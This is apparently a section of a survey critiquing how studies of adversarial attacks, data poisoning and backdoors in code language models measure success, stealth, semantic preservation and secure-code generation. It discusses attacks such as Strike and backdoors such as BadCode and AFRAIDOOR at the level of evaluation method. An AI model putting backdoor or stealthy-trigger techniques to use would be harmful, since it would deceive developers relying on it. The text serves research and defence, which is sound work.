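
Du and colleagues count an attack on summarisation as successful only if the new summary scores zero. An attack that lowers a summary's score from 40 to 10 causes a relative degradation of 75% but counts as a failure under this rule.

Failure is easier to define in classification tasks, but papers still calculate attack success rates with different denominators. If a model classifies 700 of 1,000 programs correctly, and an attacker alters those 700 and flips 350 of the verdicts, the success rate is 50% when divided by the programs attacked and 35% when divided by all the programs.

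| What counts as success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A flipped verdict, among programs the model got right | 350 / 700 | 50% |
| A flipped verdict, among all programs | 350 / 1,000 | 35% |
| Any wrong verdict after the attack, among all programs | 650 / 1,000 | 65% |

Suppose that 40% of the altered programs, or 280, don't compile or no longer do the same thing. If these are spread evenly, 210 of the 350 flipped verdicts remain, and the first two rates fall to 30% and 21%. Removing the invalid programs from the denominator as well gives 210 out of 420, or 50% again. But the invalid programs may be more common among the flipped verdicts, since broken code can look strange to a model and so mislead it more often. If all 280 were among the flipped verdicts, only 70 valid ones would remain, or 10% of the programs the model got right.

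The denominator matters just as much in real experiments. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents Strike, an attack that rewrites parts of a program and then renames its variables. Strike succeeded on 98.9% of the programs that CodeBERT had correctly classified as vulnerable or not vulnerable. The tested models had a clean accuracy of only 64% to 65% on this task, so Strike flipped the verdict on roughly 64% of all the programs.

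Query counts have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues average only over successful attacks:

$$\text{Query} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{successes}} q_i}{\text{number of successes}}$$

where $q_i$ is the number of queries used in attack $i$. If the 350 successful attacks in the example took 200 queries each, the result is 200, even if the 350 failures took 1,000 queries each. Duan and colleagues divide all queries by all attacked programs, which would give 600. An attacker who wants to know the cost of one success needs a third figure, 420,000 queries divided by 350 successes, or 1,200. Counting only successes favours an attack that works on easy programs and wastes thousands of queries on the rest.

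Neither formula accounts for help from other models. Strike uses a separate language model to suggest changes, making about four requests per program in vulnerability detection. When Duan and colleagues switched this helper model from OpenChat-3.5 to GPT-5-nano in attacks on CodeGPT, the average number of queries fell from 1,409 to 332, but the success rate also fell from 98.8% to 91.5%, so the two measures need to be read together.

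Chen and colleagues give the usual formula for a detector's false positive rate, but define it in words as the share of positive items that are predicted wrongly. If "positive" means poisoned, as it usually does, that is the share of poisoned items the detector misses. The filter in the first section found 80 of 100 poisoned functions and wrongly flagged 200 of 9,900 clean ones, so its false positive rate is 2% by the formula and 20% by the written definition.

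### Whether the altered programs still work

Most attacks on finished models rely on changes that are supposed to preserve a program's behaviour. Researchers check this in very different ways, and many only check that the program compiles, although a program can compile and still behave differently. Zhou and colleagues found that code produced by random renaming compiled only 27% to 31% of the time, while code from ACCENT always compiled.

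*NatGVD* (2025), which attacks vulnerability detectors, used both kinds of check. All its altered files compiled. Two of its authors also compared 100 randomly chosen files with the originals by hand and found no change in behaviour. With a sample of 100, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

The most worrying result is that 23 of 39 supposedly harmless code transformations could change what a function does. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) took the transformations from the published code of four earlier papers, including Quiring and co-workers' attack on authorship attribution and the defence RoPGen. It applied them to C functions from Devign and checked up to 20 results for each transformation.

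Researchers therefore can't safely reuse a published transformation without testing it on their own data. The 59% figure is not the share of altered programs in those papers that were broken, because Hort and colleagues rejected a transformation after finding a single error and ran its code on functions it may not have been designed for.

Duan and colleagues went further. They put each altered function back into its original file in Juliet, a collection of small test programs with known flaws, then compiled and ran both the original and altered programs. An altered vulnerable program had to fail in the same way as the original, and an altered harmless one had to finish normally with the same output.

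| Model | Programs they could test | Behaviour preserved | Success before this check | Success after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 88.3% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| CodeGPT | 88.2% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| CodeT5 | 87.8% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 96.4% |

Between 1.2% and 1.6% of the tested programs failed, which hardly affects the conclusion. Duan and colleagues left out another 12% of programs because they couldn't compile or run them reliably, and these could matter more. If the attack had failed on all of them, its success rate against CodeBERT would be 86%. They also couldn't run the programs used for clone detection and summarisation, most of which are isolated fragments.

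Researchers have to decide which differences in a program's behaviour matter. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports a manual check of 63 changes to three software projects. Of these, 58 preserved behaviour completely, and the other five changed only how the program handled a missing value. In one case, the original crashed and the altered version used a default. The researchers accepted these changes because their test files were never empty. That is reasonable for the vulnerability they were studying, but a detector that looks for any defect could correctly classify the two versions differently.

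Changing code without affecting its behaviour is even harder across a whole repository. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) explains that a familiar function name may have a different meaning in some part of a project, and that swapping the two sides of an addition is safe for numbers but not for text. A program can also inspect its own structure, so even added code that never runs can affect its behaviour. One altered repository may contain thousands of changes. If each of 1,000 changes has a 99.9% chance of being safe, independently of the others, the repository has only a 37% chance of working as before. The researchers therefore skip any place where they can't establish that a change is safe.

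The permitted changes also differ from paper to paper. *Auto-SPT* (2025) compares 11 earlier papers, which used nine different combinations of six common transformations. Hort and colleagues found 94 transformations in 28 publications. Of these publications, 25 renamed variables, but only 12 added unused code, the next most common change. An attack that may also rewrite loops has more ways to succeed than one that may only change names, even if its search method is no better.

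### Measuring stealth

Some researchers measure stealth by asking people to find altered code, and others ask people or a model to rate how natural it looks. The results depend heavily on what the judges know and how much altered code they see.

In *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023), their study of BadCode, Sun and co-workers told participants about backdoors in image or text models, then showed them 100 snippets, 25 of them poisoned. The participants easily recognised an earlier attack that inserted unused code, with F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.98. Like the scores of automatic filters, these don't carry over to real training data, where poison is much rarer. For example, a reader who finds 23 of the 25 poisoned snippets and wrongly flags five of the 75 clean ones has an F1 score of 0.87. If only 1% of the snippets were poisoned, a reader with the same error rates would score about 0.22.

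Many of these studies are also small. *SABER* (2024) used three graduate students, who looked at 21 or 22 poisoned samples per attack from each of two datasets. The researchers recorded how many samples the participants found and how long they took, as Yang, Xu and colleagues did in their study of AFRAIDOOR. This assumes that well-hidden triggers take longer to find, but a slow reader may just be more careful.

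Duan and colleagues had 12 experienced programmers rate 330 pairs of original and altered code. Their ratings agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.679 (like kappa, this corrects for chance agreement). But the programmers saw both versions side by side, while someone reviewing a stranger's code has no original to compare it with.

*Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced human judges with GPT-4. GPT-4 gave the names in code altered by ALERT an average score of 1.94 out of 5, whereas the four programmers in the original ALERT study gave an average of 3.95. The two studies used different code and instructions, so both scores may be right. Both GPT-4 and the programmers rated ALERT above MHM, which suggests that rankings are more comparable between studies than scores.

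Mu and colleagues conclude that over 80% of the altered programs are detectable. Programmers also choose bad names, so whether low naturalness scores support this conclusion depends on how ordinary code scores. They also state in their introduction that no attack scored above 2, but BeamAttack averaged 2.33 in their results.

Automatic similarity scores don't need human judges, but they barely distinguish one attack from another. When Duan and colleagues compared original and altered code by their representations inside a language model, the average similarity for every attack was between 93% and 99% on every task. Chen and colleagues also warn that a change people would overlook can score as large on such a measure, and a change they would notice can score as small. BadCode's evidence for stealth comes from human readers and AFRAIDOOR's partly from automatic detectors, so "stealthier" may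 mean different things in the two papers.

### Datasets, models and shared code

A recount of the tables in Chen and colleagues' survey shows how concentrated the choice of models was:

| Model | Year | Studies out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 2020 | 24 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 2020 | 12 |
| CodeT5 | 2021 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1 |

The table of models omits Code Llama and two Claude models, which the survey mentions elsewhere, but adding them wouldn't change the overall pattern.

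The studies varied more in the datasets they used. CodeSearchNet was the most common, with 12 studies, followed by BigCloneBench with nine and programs from the Google Code Jam competition with eight. Even papers on the same task often use different data. For vulnerability detection, Hort and colleagues used Devign, Duan and colleagues used Juliet, and Mu and colleagues used a benchmark from the security organisation OWASP. The survey's table describes Devign as Java and links to Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, so anyone who used it to find Devign would get the wrong data.

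By late 2026, programmers were using much larger models inside coding agents, but some new research still targeted older, smaller ones. Duan and colleagues tested Strike on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5 in September 2026. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (June 2026) included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 among its targets. Small models are useful for research because anyone can retrain them cheaply and inspect their weights, and because researchers can use them to compare a new attack with older ones.

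Nobody knows how to convert results from small models into results for large ones. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) found that CodeBERT and other models of its size (125 million parameters) were harder to mislead than DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion). In code translation, by contrast, Wu and colleagues found that large models lost less performance than small ones.

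Results can also vary between runs with the same model and data. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, one baseline for code repair has an average score of 57.8, plus or minus 30.2. A paper that reported a single run could easily have given a figure near 30 or 85. Duan and colleagues ran each automatic experiment three times and tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

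Shared code lets other researchers rerun an experiment under new conditions. Chen and colleagues list code links for 40 of the 68 studies (59%), but the link for the study by Schuster and colleagues leads to a different paper's code, leaving 39. Hort and colleagues found code for 19 of their 28 publications, a similar share.

Even when a paper links to its code, other researchers can't always use it. Sun and colleagues had to rebuild CodeDetector, although Chen and colleagues list a repository for it. Duan and colleagues couldn't run BeamAttack on Juliet because BeamAttack's released code requires data prepared in a particular way and doesn't include the program that prepares it. Trained models are released less often than code. Hort and colleagues examined 12 entries in a public ranking of defect detectors, and only three came with a version already fine-tuned for the task. Researchers who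 fine-tune their own copy are attacking a slightly different model.

Some researchers have a good reason not to publish their code. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) withheld its attack code to limit misuse and invited other researchers to get in touch. Withholding code still makes independent comparison slower.

### Benchmarks for secure code generation

Surveys often cover both attacks on models and the insecure code that models write without being attacked. Researchers who study unattacked models and those who poison a model to write vulnerable code both need a way to decide whether the output is vulnerable. Many use static analysis, which checks code for known insecure patterns without running it. Others attack the generated program with an exploit and see whether it succeeds.

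An empty function contains no insecure pattern, so a model can score well on security by writing code that does nothing. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation*, therefore used three measures from earlier work. A model writes $n$ programs for a task, of which $c$ pass the functional tests and $s$ also pass the security tests. For $k$ programs drawn at random, the measures are

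$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right], \quad \text{secure-pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right], \quad \text{secure@pass}_k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{c-s}{k}}{\binom{c}{k}}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks. When $k$ is 1, these are the shares of programs that work, that both work and are secure, and that are secure among those that work. Patir and colleagues tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini in four ways on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks that checks security by running tests:

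| Method | Works | Works and is secure | Secure, among programs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 84.9% | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Request that mentions security | 82.4% | 72.3% | 87.8% |
| Model criticises and revises its code | 59.7% | 57.1% | 95.8% |
| Model works as a coding agent | 96.6% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

Self-criticism ranks first in the final column and last in the other two. It often made code safer through changes that broke it. In one case, the model replaced the required encryption mode with a stronger one, so the rest of the system could no longer decrypt the data.

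The choice of benchmark can also change a ranking. Training Qwen2.5 with SafeCoder, a method meant to make models write safer code, lowered its share of working, secure programs on CWEval from 41.2% to 40.3%. On BaxBench, where models write whole web applications, the same training raised this share from 3.8% to 8.4%.

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in a position paper for an AAAI symposium, cite a larger drop for SVEN. By one count, its code was secure 71.9% of the time, but it was both secure and working only 29.1% of the time. They also compare how researchers tested five such methods. SVEN's developers used 60 scenarios of their own and the static analyser CodeQL, while PromSec's used other data and two other analysers. A security rate of 80% would therefore mean something different for each method.

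Analysers can give different results for the same program. Tessa and colleagues describe a function written by SVEN that could let an attacker run code on the host computer. CodeQL missed the flaw because it failed to track the attacker's data inside an error-handling block, but both GPT-4o and another analyser, Bandit, flagged it. Tessa and colleagues call SVEN's 29.1% an upper bound, since more analysers would find more flaws. That holds only if the analysers already used raised no false alarms, because false alarms would lower the measured figure.

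Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A.S.E*, chose static analysis, arguing that general-purpose tests such as BaxBench's miss vulnerabilities. Their benchmark removes vulnerable code from real web projects and asks a model to fill the gap. For each project, they wrote analysis rules known to find the original flaw. Patir and colleagues prefer exploits, because a static warning may reflect how the analyser works rather than a real weakness. A successful exploit proves that code is vulnerable, but code that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to others.

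Lian and colleagues' selection also favours static analysis. They kept only vulnerabilities that existing analysers could already detect, so the benchmark can't show how models handle flaws those tools miss. Their overall score is a weighted average of three measures, with 60% of the weight on security, 30% on quality and 10% on stability. Security is the share of attempts that reduce the number of warnings. Quality is the share that merge into the project and pass basic checks, which doesn't include testing whether the feature works. Stability measures how little the results vary between runs. Five of the 26 models show how much the ranking depends on the measure:

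| Model | Overall | Security | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.0 (1st) | 46.7 (2nd) | 91.6 (2nd) |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 60.2 (3rd) | 48.0 (1st) | 82.1 (8th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.1 (6th) | 34.8 (12th) | 92.4 (1st) |
| GPT-4o | 55.1 (8th) | 45.7 (3rd) | 72.5 (15th) |
| o3 | 10.2 (26th) | 0.4 (26th) | 0.4 (26th) |

Moving a tenth of the total weight from quality to security would put GPT-4o ahead of Claude Sonnet 4. Almost all of o3's 10.2 points come from its stability score of 98.9, which is high because it failed consistently. Fewer than 1% of its attempts merged and passed the checks, so its low security score is weak evidence about whether it writes secure code. If the score counted only code that merged, o3 would move from last place to first based on one or two attempts.

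### What a common benchmark would have to fix

Researchers could solve part of the problem without a benchmark by publishing raw counts. Anyone who knows how many programs a model got right, how many the attacker altered, how many remained valid and how many verdicts changed can calculate every version of the success rate. A common benchmark would also have to fix:

- the programs, the allowed changes and a test of behaviour that runs the code, with untestable programs reported separately;
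- the attacker's access and query limit, with failed attempts included in the count;
- the exact version of each model, including a small one for comparison with older work and at least one in current use, plus the settings of any agent around it;
- the number of poisoned examples as well as the poisoning rate, and the number of repeated runs;
- a control, such as the same model without the poison or the same program with random changes;
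- the false positive rate at which to compare detectors, and the instructions and share of altered code for human judges;
- for generated code, a functional test and a security test on the same program.

The control matters because even arbitrary edits can change many of a model's predictions. Hort and colleagues applied the 16 transformations that had passed their check to the Devign test set, without searching for harmful ones, and two defect detectors changed their predictions 49% of the time. An attack that flips half of such a detector's predictions may therefore be no better than arbitrary editing.

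The main objection to a fixed benchmark is that developers will learn to pass it. They may accidentally train on the test programs or adjust a defence until it handles the listed attacks. Duan and colleagues' experiments on defending models show how misleading a fixed set can be. They trained models on Strike's examples and tested them on a stored set of altered programs. The models averaged 68.6% on Strike's stored examples and about 64% on ordinary code. The models had not become better at handling attacked code than ordinary code. The stored set was probably easier because it contained only programs that the original models had classified correctly. Duan and colleagues say that such sets don't measure robustness in general.

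New test programs reduce the risk of memorisation. Lian and colleagues added 80 altered versions of their 40 original tasks. The models did about equally well on both sets, which suggests they had not simply memorised the originals. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* generates variants instead of relying on a fixed set.

But fresh variants don't adapt to a defence as an attacker would. Tessa and colleagues describe security as a worst-case property, and an average over any prepared set of inputs can miss the one input that gets through. Wu and colleagues also want evaluations to include adaptive attackers. A benchmark could fix the query limit, the allowed changes and the time available, and let attackers choose their method. Its results would depend partly on the attackers' skill, so a defence that survived a weak team's attempt would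 need testing again.
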